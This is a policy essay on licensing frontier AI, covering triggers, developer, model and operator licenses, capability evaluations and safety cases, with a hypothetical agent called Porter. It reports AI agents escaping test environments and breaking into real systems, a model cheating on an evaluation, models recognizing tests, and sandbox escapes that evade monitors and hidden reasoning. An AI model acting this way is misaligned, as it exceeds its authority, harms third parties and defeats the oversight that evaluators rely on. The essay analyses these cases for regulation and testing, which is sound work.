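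When METR tests a model, its staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on practice tasks before they measure anything. A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. More training can also change what a model can do, and De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that cheap methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do this without bringing the model over a compute threshold.

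Aguirre uses the phrase "can easily be made to" so that a chatbot would count as autonomous if a customer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon. But how easy this is depends on the tools that other people have published, so a model could move up a tier without any change by its maker. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, the exception for passive systems will cover few of the most capable general models.

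Drafters who want approval to mean anything after the first month need a rule on "substantial modification", a change large enough to require fresh approval. For autonomy, it would have to catch:

- further training, however little computation it takes
- new tools, accounts or permissions
- longer memory or longer unattended runs
- removal of a step at which a person had to approve an action
- connections to other agents that can pass on work or access

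De Mooy argues that risk increasingly comes from agents working together, and wants reviewers to look at the whole system, including which models call which others and what data the models can access.

The agency could approve Porter within stated limits, such as a list of tools, a spending ceiling and a maximum of 12 hours without human review. Larkfield would apply again before exceeding them. The rule should require comparing each new version with the one the agency approved, not just the previous one, because ten small upgrades could add up to a different product. Full retesting after every upgrade is unrealistic because one time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least a week or two. Routine updates would therefore need a shorter set of tests. When a customer adds the tools, who must apply depends on who holds the license.

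### Four systems under four triggers

Which systems need a license depends heavily on the trigger a law uses. Suppose four countries use different triggers. The first sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, a figure in several US bills, and the second sets one of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI development. The third tests whether a system can give serious help with biological weapons or with breaking into networks. The fourth requires a license for systems that are both highly autonomous and highly general.

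Four products come up for review. A large technology company offers a protein-structure model and a chatbot without tools, which it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A startup sells a coding assistant built on a downloaded model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a programmer must approve each command the assistant runs. The fourth product is Porter, which Larkfield trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield spends $400 million a year on AI.

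| System | 10^26 operations | Developer spending | Dangerous-capability test | Autonomy plus generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Misses | Catches | Probably misses | Misses |
| Chatbot without tools | Catches | Catches | Catches if it can guide a weapon maker | Misses as sold |
| Supervised coding assistant | Misses | Misses | Catches if it can write working attacks | Misses while a person approves commands |
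| Porter | Misses | Misses | Catches if it can break into networks | Catches |

The compute trigger misses Porter, but would have caught it if Larkfield had used twice as many operations. Such near misses will become more common as training gets more efficient. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same trend, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Size can also mislead, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that some large models are harmless and some small ones dangerous. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, and a model for designing viruses might not need much more than AlphaFold did.

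A licensing trigger based on company spending would cover a protein model just because a rich company made it. This trigger makes more sense for duties that apply to the whole company, such as protecting its research secrets or watching for sabotage by employees. A test for dangerous capabilities comes closest to measuring what regulators fear, but it detects only dangers that someone has thought to test for, and the developer learns the result after paying for the training.

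No single trigger is good enough. De Mooy would use a compute threshold or similar cutoff as a first screen, followed by dangerous-capability tests and checks for later changes. That seems right, as long as the screen decides only who must run the tests. The screen would miss Porter, so an agency would also need the power to call in a smaller system when there is evidence that it belongs in the top tier. Any of these cutoffs will be somewhat arbitrary, but LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that governments set cutoffs on continuous quantities in every other field too, and that the figures need regular updating.

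### The case for and against a narrow class

Licensing only a small class of systems would reduce the agency's work and let most people use AI without waiting for an official. Aguirre argues that humanity would lose surprisingly little by relying on "Tool AI", meaning narrow, passive or modest systems that stay under human control. A medical researcher could use a protein model or a very knowledgeable chatbot, and neither would need the strictest approval. Some companies might also remove autonomy from their systems to avoid licensing, and those that actually did so would be building the kind of product Aguirre wants.

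However, some companies would change only how they describe their systems. Larkfield could call Porter a shopping assistant, add an approval button that customers can disable, or sell the payment tools through another firm. It could also split Porter into five agents, each too narrow to need a license, that together do everything the original did. Aguirre recommends building capable systems out of limited parts that people can monitor. To distinguish such a system from Larkfield's five agents, an agency would have to classify the whole system and check whether people really control it.

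A narrow class also leaves out systems that are dangerous without having all three properties. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen needs no autonomy, because its user can do the laboratory work. Aguirre recognizes this and says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Adding more such exceptions would make the law safer but would also widen the class.

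The top tier may also be larger than Aguirre expected. In early 2025 he described full autonomy as something AI still lacked, but the leading companies now sell general agents that finish week-long tasks. A regulator could reasonably put every leading model in RT-3. The companies could cite Epoch's results to argue that their models do not match experts across a broad range of work. With so much money at stake, they would probably challenge the classification in court.

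Much depends on who has to prove whether a product needs a license. In Aguirre's liability scheme, a developer that wants an exemption for a weak, narrow or passive system must make a safety case, which an agency or accredited auditor must approve. For systems far enough below the compute caps, credible compute figures are enough. If a licensing law worked the same way, Larkfield would have to show that nobody could easily make Porter autonomous, and relabeling it would not be enough. But the agency would have to review exemption claims as well as license applications, and would lose some of the time that a narrow class was supposed to save.

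## Who would hold the license: developers, models or operators

A licensing law could require fresh permission when a customer turns a company's chatbot into an agent that can spend money. The law would then have to specify who applies. It could license the company that builds models (the developer), each model, or whoever runs agents on a model (the operator). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of existing frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules set largely similar duties for developers, such as assessing and reducing risks, but differ in what they govern.

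### Licensing the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should focus on large AI companies more than on particular models or uses. Their sample statute applies to companies that spend at least $1 billion a year. Larkfield spends less than that, but suppose legislators choose a lower threshold that includes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, and the options they describe range from disclosure to oversight as close as that of nuclear plants. A company license would be near the strict end.

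Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan list do not depend on any model's properties. A foreign government could steal a training method and build its own model with it. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check. Testing Porter would reveal none of this. Testing models one at a time can also miss risks that arise when they are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, yet a company that used both could create a serious risk.

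Ball and Ramakrishnan's main analogy is with banks. They think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's financial product than a drug, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the company has to keep responding. Regulators approve the drug itself because what its maker does after shipping it rarely makes it more dangerous, but they supervise the bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

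To get a developer license, Larkfield would show the agency how it guards its weights, vets its staff and tests its models, and who inside the company can stop a release. Inspectors would return regularly. Larkfield might need new permission if it changed owners, but would not need it for a new version of Porter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report periodically on new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying, and report separately on any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. Larkfield would then report such a decision whether it called the result a new model or an update. A licensing law could go further and make Larkfield wait for the agency's answer before going ahead.

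Without such a wait, a developer license would have the same gap as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. A well-run company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, because nobody outside the company would have assessed the model.

The bank analogy also fails for open weights, because once Larkfield has published Porter's weights, better procedures at Larkfield cannot make other people's copies safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own reasoning therefore seems to favor supervising the company when models stay on its computers, and approving the product when anyone can download it.

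A developer license is also hard to enforce against a single model. If only one of a developer's models is faulty, an agency that can act only against the whole company must shut down all of the developer's products or do nothing. Drafters could avoid this by allowing partial suspensions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models that smaller developers build behind the frontier. They worry less about companies splitting their research among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. Bank regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious.

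New York requires large frontier developers to register, but they do not need the state's approval before releasing a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by January 1, 2027, publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Licensing each model

Under a model license, the agency examines Porter itself and decides whether Larkfield may take a particular step with it, which the law must specify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points to nuclear reactors, whose developers need a construction permit and then an operating license. A permit to train a model would resemble the construction permit. The model would not exist yet, so the agency could judge only Larkfield's plans, such as its security and the test results that would make it stop training.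 But only a training permit can prevent a dangerous model from being created, which matters if thieves might copy it.

The next step that could require a license is internal use, which can do harm, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The law firm DWT (2026) reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack, and that about 700 carried it out. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a license required only for release would not have covered them. But Larkfield has to run Porter before it gets a license, to collect evidence for its application. The agency could allow this on conditions about containment and monitoring.

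Approval at release gives the agency a finished product to test, but developers keep changing their products. Suppose Larkfield updates Porter every month and a full review takes three months. Three versions would always be awaiting approval, and customers would be using an older one with security flaws that Larkfield had already fixed in the newer versions. The agency could let urgent fixes go ahead and review them afterward. For everything else it would need the rule on substantial modification, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write a good one, because developers build new systems by fine-tuning and combining old ones.

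People other than the original developer make many of those changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face site hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. It cites research in which several cheap techniques improved a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

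Williams and colleagues would start by regulating the original developer and monitoring the firms that modify its models. If those firms later needed rules too, they would require a firm to register when it had knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards or had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. The firm would then have to show that its changes left the original safety case intact or that it had dealt with the added danger. This would spare most of the thousands of firms that adapt models from registering, but it could miss a firm that weakened the safeguards by accident and had no reason to suspect it.

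Customers could help enforce a model license. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence about their training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that a customer's software might check the register every time it calls the model. The power to suspend registration brings the register close to a license that developers get just by filing the required information. The register would also cover foreign developers who want American customers. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own internal use should have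 to check.

### Licensing whoever runs the agents

An operator license would apply to a business that runs AI agents, whether or not it built the model. The agency would review which accounts and tools the agents can use, who supervises them and how quickly that person can stop them. The business would apply before running any agents, and again before giving them new powers. An operator license would not cover a developer's training runs, and it would be hard to enforce against operators who hide their identity.

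The agency would need to know whose agent did what. A model identifier is not enough because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, agents from the same release share the same hash of their weights, a short code computed from the file. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ID for each instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. The ID could lead to the person or company responsible, as a license plate does for a car. It could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, so that an investigator could trace a harmful job split into innocent-looking parts. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private until a court asked for it.

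*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends logging every action and handoff between agents. It advises organizations to decide in advance who will be accountable, rather than rely on finding a single culprit afterward.

An ID could also carry the agent's legal status. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for two levels of registration, modeled on corporate law. The basic level would give an agent a unique identifier. The standard level would also record the agent's function, responsible deployer, permitted data and degree of autonomy, and would offer deployers legal protections in return.

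Governments have made little progress on identifying AI agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the United States has no federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating work to an agent. Estonia planned to let people and companies register several agents each, but has narrowed the first stage to one agent per individual. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that experts still see security risks. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could steal agent IDs or use them to pick out valuable targets.

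The US Senate bill closest to an operator license is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Mark Warner of Virginia published as a draft in June and introduced in July. It covers agents that act for consumers on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Under the draft, the platforms would have to open interfaces to these agents, and an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before using the interfaces. Agents would have to keep records of their actions and could not hand their authority to another company's agent without the user's permission. The commission could deregister a provider whose agents broke the rules.

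The draft lets the commission accept a provider's own statement that it complies, subject to an evaluation within 180 days, and lets independent bodies certify providers. Both checks could be weak. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one. DWT also notes that the bill does not address agents that take control of a user's browser and act as the user. A deregistered provider might switch to that method.

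An agency would also have far too many operators to study each one. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organizations on Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. A general permit with standard conditions would suit most operators, and the agency could save individual review for those whose agents have dangerous powers.

An operator knows what it asked its agents to do and what they have done, but usually knows little about the model's training. Williams and colleagues found that even firms that fine-tune a model may lack the information to spot risks they have added. Trials on the operator's own tasks will miss rare faults. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 jobs, a trial of 1,000 jobs has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but 4,000 agents doing 50 jobs a day would cause 20 harmful incidents daily.

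It therefore makes sense to hold operators responsible for what they control, such as permissions, spending limits, records and the means to stop an agent. For the model itself, an operator could have the same duty as Hadfield's buyers, to check that the version is registered. The model's supplier would then have to tell the operator of every significant change.

### Data centers and combined licenses

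Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed licensing large data centers, which would indirectly regulate the developers and operators who rent computers there. Before a center opened, and again when it expanded, the agency would examine how it protects model weights and checks its customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) models these customer checks on banking. A provider would identify each large customer, ask what the computing was for, and look for signs that the answer was false. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers can probably tell training from ordinary use with data they already collect. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), providers would have to refuse unverified customers large amounts of computing.

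Checks by compute providers would work better for training than for agents, because a provider may see that a customer is running a model at scale without knowing whether its agents are ordering supplies or breaking into networks. A developer that owned its data centers would also be checking itself.

A country can require several licenses at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to train risky frontier systems, and that access to the newest chips could also depend on accepting it. Aviation regulators go further and certify the aircraft's design, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilot.

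For AI, approving a model would correspond to certifying an aircraft design, and licensing an operator to certifying an airline. The aircraft manufacturer's certificate covers making copies of the design, which is trivial for AI because model weights can be copied exactly. An AI inspector would instead check whether the model customers use today is the one the agency approved, which Hadfield says is hard to tell from outside the company. The pilot has no obvious counterpart, but it could be the employee who supervises the agents, or perhaps the agent itself.

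### One accident, three firms

Suppose Larkfield trains a model and obtains every license it needs. Merrow, a 30-person firm, then fine-tunes the model on records of past purchases so that it can buy supplies for hotels. In many of those records, hotel staff used a borrowed password to get into a supplier's system. Training on these records weakens the model's tendency to stop when it lacks permission. Merrow checks that its version gets good prices but does not test the safeguards.

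Tolland, a third firm, runs 4,000 agents on Merrow's version. To save money, it turns off the step where a person approves unusual actions, and it gives all the agents the same ID. During a towel shortage, the agents break into 300 suppliers' systems to reserve stock, and several systems crash.

| License | Who needed one | Who breached the rules | Whose license the agency could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
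| Developer | Larkfield | Nobody, unless Larkfield had a duty to monitor firms that modify its models | Larkfield's, if it neglected that duty |
| Model | Larkfield for the original, and Merrow if its changes counted as a substantial modification | Merrow, if it needed approval | The original model's, if it proved too easy to weaken; Merrow has none to lose |
| Operator | Tolland | Tolland, if its license required human approval and separate IDs | Tolland's |
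| Data center | The owner of the computers that run the agents | Nobody, if the owner checked Tolland properly | The owner's, if it skipped the checks |

Withdrawing Larkfield's developer license would punish thousands of customers who had nothing to do with hotels, and it might not stop the agents if Merrow had downloaded the weights. Under a model license, the agency would have to fine Merrow or order it to stop, because Merrow would have no approval to revoke. Merrow might not have needed to apply for approval under the rule Williams and colleagues sketched, because it weakened the safeguards by accident.

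Withdrawing Tolland's license would stop its agents if suppliers and data centers refused to serve unlicensed agents. Tolland's 4,000 agents share an ID, so the agency could not tell which of them broke in and would have to stop them all. Merrow's other customers could keep running the same weakened model under their own valid licenses.

With all four licenses in place, the agency could tell the data center to cut Tolland off that day, then order Merrow to withdraw its version from everyone else. Larkfield's position would depend on whether it should have foreseen that some old purchase records could undo its safeguards. Williams and colleagues would require original developers to consider such modifications when assessing a model's risks, so Larkfield could not defend itself just by showing that its own version was safe.

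## What an applicant would have to prove

Larkfield would have to persuade the agency that Porter is safe enough before selling it to any hotel. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) details how such an application might work. The plan would adapt the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft designs and create a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy.

Salvador divides a model's life into five phases and requires approval between each phase and the next. Larkfield first reports how much computation it plans to use. If the figure is above 10^26 operations, it enters the process and needs authorization to train. During training, Larkfield and the agency draw up a list of requirements and a plan of experiments. The agency must accept both, along with the finished model, before the final round of testing. The last approval, for deployment, comes with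 a list of permitted uses, and any other use is unlawful, even inside the company.

Porter would fall below the threshold, but the agency could also review smaller models with novel designs or worrying projected capabilities. Salvador accepts that a new regime might start by requiring approval before release and later add approval before training, when models become more attractive to thieves.

### Threat models

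A threat model describes how a system could cause a particular harm, including who would do what, which of the system's abilities they would need, and what might stop them. One threat model for Porter might be that a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. Another might be that Porter itself gets into a supplier's accounts because that is the quickest way to finish a job. These need different tests because only the first involves a user trying to defeat Porter's safeguards.

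In Salvador's plan, the threat models lead to a "certification basis", a list of requirements that together should make the model ready for release. Each requirement should be specific and have a reliable test. The list can grow during training. For example, if early versions suggest that a model will be able to browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey the files that website owners use to mark pages off limits to automated programs.

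The obvious weakness is that the list may leave something out. Salvador counts this among the "deep" problems, which need much more work before approval regulation can succeed, and warns that very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety while missing important risks. The plan would therefore rely more on broad principles while regulators are still inexperienced.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a leading developer now handles the problem. It covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). One of the eight main claims in the misalignment argument is that the threat modeling is sufficient. An agency would find that claim unusually hard to check, because disproving it would require identifying a danger that nobody had written down.

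### What a capability evaluation can establish

Suppose the agency tests whether Porter can break into a well-defended network by setting up a copy of one. A successful break-in would largely settle the question, but a failure would show only that Porter couldn't do it with the tools, prompts and time the examiners gave it. Someone with a better scaffold might succeed next month. Salvador would therefore require applicants to try to elicit the most dangerous performance they can, using every method that will be open to users after release, including retraining if the model is open-weight.

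A successful break-in would be stronger evidence than a failed one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the examiners think there is a 30% chance that Porter has the skill. Their test detects the skill 60% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 2% of the time when it is absent. If Porter breaks in, the chance that it has the skill rises to 93%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 15%. A failed break-in would be much stronger evidence that Porter lacks the skill if the test detected the skill 99% of the time, but examiners rarely know their own test's detection rate.

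Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a monitor to find cheating in its capability tests, and treats the number of cases the monitor found as a minimum. In one test, a setup error made the task impossible. According to AISI, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. A high score on that test would have been poor evidence of the skill it was meant to measure, though the attempt itself was informative about the model.

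Tests also become too easy as models improve. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be useful. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could easily automate the work of junior researchers. A regulator could hardly base a license on the opinions of 16 of the applicant's employees, even if they knew the model better than anyone else.

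Running the tests can cause harm. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. If a licensing agency had depended on AISI alone, applicants would have had to wait or go without the tests.

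### Safeguards and the security of the weights

If Porter can break into networks, Larkfield has to show that customers cannot easily get it to do so. The usual method is to pay skilled outsiders to defeat the safeguards and to record how long they take. By late 2025, AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried, though the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Larkfield therefore cannot credibly promise that nobody will get through, but it can try to show that doing so takes more time and skill than most criminals have, and that its staff would notice the attempt.

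An average failure rate is a bad guide here because attackers choose what to ask and can keep asking. If one attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The agency would want to know how quickly Larkfield blocks an account that keeps trying.

A licensing agency would also want to know where an applicant's safeguards are running. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Testing the filters' strength would not have revealed this gap,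 but an inspector with a map of the company's systems might have found it.

The requirement to secure the weights comes earlier, because a thief can copy a model before it is approved. Salvador would have the agency certify each data center at a level based on how capable an attacker it could keep out. A center that can stop an ordinary criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Similar rules would cover staff credentials and any other place where Larkfield stores the model.

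The security level Larkfield needs depends on how capable Porter will be, which nobody knows before training, so Larkfield would have to predict Porter's performance at set points during training, with a margin of error. If it overestimated, it would pay for unnecessary security, and if it underestimated, the agency could pause the training run. For instance, the agency's review board could stop the run if a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through. Larkfield therefore has a good reason to forecast honestly, though abilities that appear suddenly could still surprise both sides.

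The agency could also hire people to try to steal the weights. If they failed, that would be only weak evidence that the weights were secure, as with a failed capability test, because a government that badly wanted them might put in far more effort.

### When a system may recognize the test

Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Salvador uses the case to show that an applicant may deceive its regulator. With AI, the applicant could be honest and still submit misleading results. Porter might learn in training to behave well whenever a job looks like a test, without anyone at Larkfield intending it or knowing about it.

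Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its misalignment argument, that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the related doubt that training may simply have taught models to score well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. So Larkfield could not dismiss bad behavior in a trial by arguing that Porter knew the trial was not real. The incidents also show that a company can easily overlook its own evidence. Anthropic's first search,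 of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch it tailoring its behaviour to the test. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned in May 2026 that such methods could become less reliable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in AISI's pre-release tests, several properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

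AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model managed about six minutes. AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The study gave no figures for how often models do this unasked in ordinary use.

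In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor could see each model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a prerelease version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

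This means an examiner who finds nothing alarming in Porter's written reasoning should be less reassured than they would have been a year ago, though none of this proves that current models hide bad intentions.

### The safety case

Larkfield uses a safety case to explain to the agency what its test results show together. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) ties the safety case to the particular setting where the system will run. The claim is what Larkfield wants the agency to believe, the evidence is what Larkfield has observed, and the argument is why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw this as a tree, with one main claim at the top and supporting claims below.

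Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), group the arguments a developer could make by why a catastrophe would not happen. The simplest is that the system cannot cause one. A developer can also argue that monitoring and containment would stop the system even if it tried to cause harm, though this argument can be no stronger than the monitoring. The other two arguments are that a capable system is trustworthy and, for systems much more powerful than today's, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

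Larkfield's main claim might be that Porter is very unlikely to cause severe harm in its first year if it runs only on Larkfield's computers, never pays more than $500 at a time and stops for human review every 12 hours. A short version of the case would support this with four other claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter cannot give serious help with biological weapons | It lacks the specialist knowledge that the difficult steps require | Tests by experts using the best available tools and prompts | A better method might bring out more knowledge |
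| Criminals cannot readily use Porter to break into networks | Porter has the skill, but defeating its safeguards takes so long that Larkfield would notice | Timed attacks by outsiders, and an inspection of where the filters run | Attackers will keep trying after the tests end |
| Porter rarely exceeds its authority on its own | It stayed within its permissions in a large number of realistic jobs | Records of trial jobs, some of which the agency ran in secret | Porter may have recognized the trials |
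| Thieves cannot readily copy the weights | Larkfield's defenses match the attackers it is likely to face | Security inspections and attempted thefts | A foreign government may be more skilled than the testers |

Laying the case out like this shows the agency which claims to challenge. If Larkfield shows that each of the four routes has less than a 1 in 400 chance of leading to severe harm in a year, the total chance is below 1 in 100. The routes need not be independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But this limit holds only if the threat models have not missed a fifth route.

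Real safety arguments rarely have such tidy numbers. Anthropic's report uses phrases like "somewhat unlikely". For example, Anthropic claims it is very unlikely that severe misalignment runs through all of a model's behavior without the company knowing. It supports this claim with four separate arguments, including its experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the new ones. Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that hid its aims well could pass the direct assessment, and if earlier models had also hidden theirs, the company's experience with them would be falsely reassuring.

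Mark and Scher would have developers make a safety case for release before they start development, when most of the evidence for it would not yet exist.

### What 30,000 clean trials would prove

Enough testing seems able to settle Larkfield's claim that Porter rarely exceeds its authority. If Porter has an unknown chance *p* of doing something it has no permission to do on any one job, the probability that it completes *n* trial jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An examiner who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, this value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

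To show that Porter fails less than once in 10,000 jobs, Larkfield needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If Porter fails once, Larkfield needs about 47,000 trials in all. Running that many trials is feasible for short jobs but much harder for the week-long jobs that the best agents can now finish.

Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If Porter's customers give it a million jobs a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Reducing that to one failure a day would require a rate of 1 in a million, and showing that rate would take about three million trials without a failure. Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on what they are, since small overpayments are much less serious than break-ins. For a catastrophe that should never happen at all, counting trials hardly helps, and the agency has to rely on the rest of the safety case.

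The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure as real jobs. Ordinary shortcuts can break the first assumption. For example, Larkfield could reach 30,000 trials by running each of 300 scenarios 100 times. If Porter does much the same thing each time it meets a scenario, the agency learns only about as much as it would from 300 independent trials, enough to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

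A system that behaves differently under test breaks both assumptions, because its ability to spot a trial affects every result at once. Suppose Porter recognizes 90% of trials and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean results are then evidence about real jobs, and the upper limit on Porter's failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which would allow 1,000 failures a day at a million jobs a day. If Porter recognizes every trial, the results put no limit on what it does for customers. Larkfield cannot correct for this by running a few thousand more trials, because it doesn't know what share Porter recognizes.

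The agency could improve the trials by building them from records of real jobs, or by mixing them in with live work so that the two are hard to tell apart. Such trials are expensive, though, and the examiner would still have to estimate how often Porter recognized them as trials.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine its arguments, although no licensing law required it to. It first did so in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe. The company published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment that METR ran at four companies in early 2026. By August,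 Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web.

METR's review of the August report is probably the closest thing so far to what a licensing agency would do with a safety case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its right to veto publication or remove passages, but METR made minor changes after hearing from the company.

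Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

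An argument that rests on limited capability gets weaker with each new model. If an agency had licensed Anthropic's July models on these grounds, it would have needed new evidence to extend the approval to their successors. A reviewer who saw only the public report, without the withheld examples, would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers could not fully check METR's reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,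 saying it could help competitors.

An agency with legal powers would not have to negotiate for access. Salvador proposes giving the agency the whole model, including the weights, and letting it repeat a sample of the company's experiments, ideally without announcing which ones. The agency could also run tests that applicants had never seen. Trade secrets would still keep much of the evidence from the public, which would have to trust the agency instead of the company.

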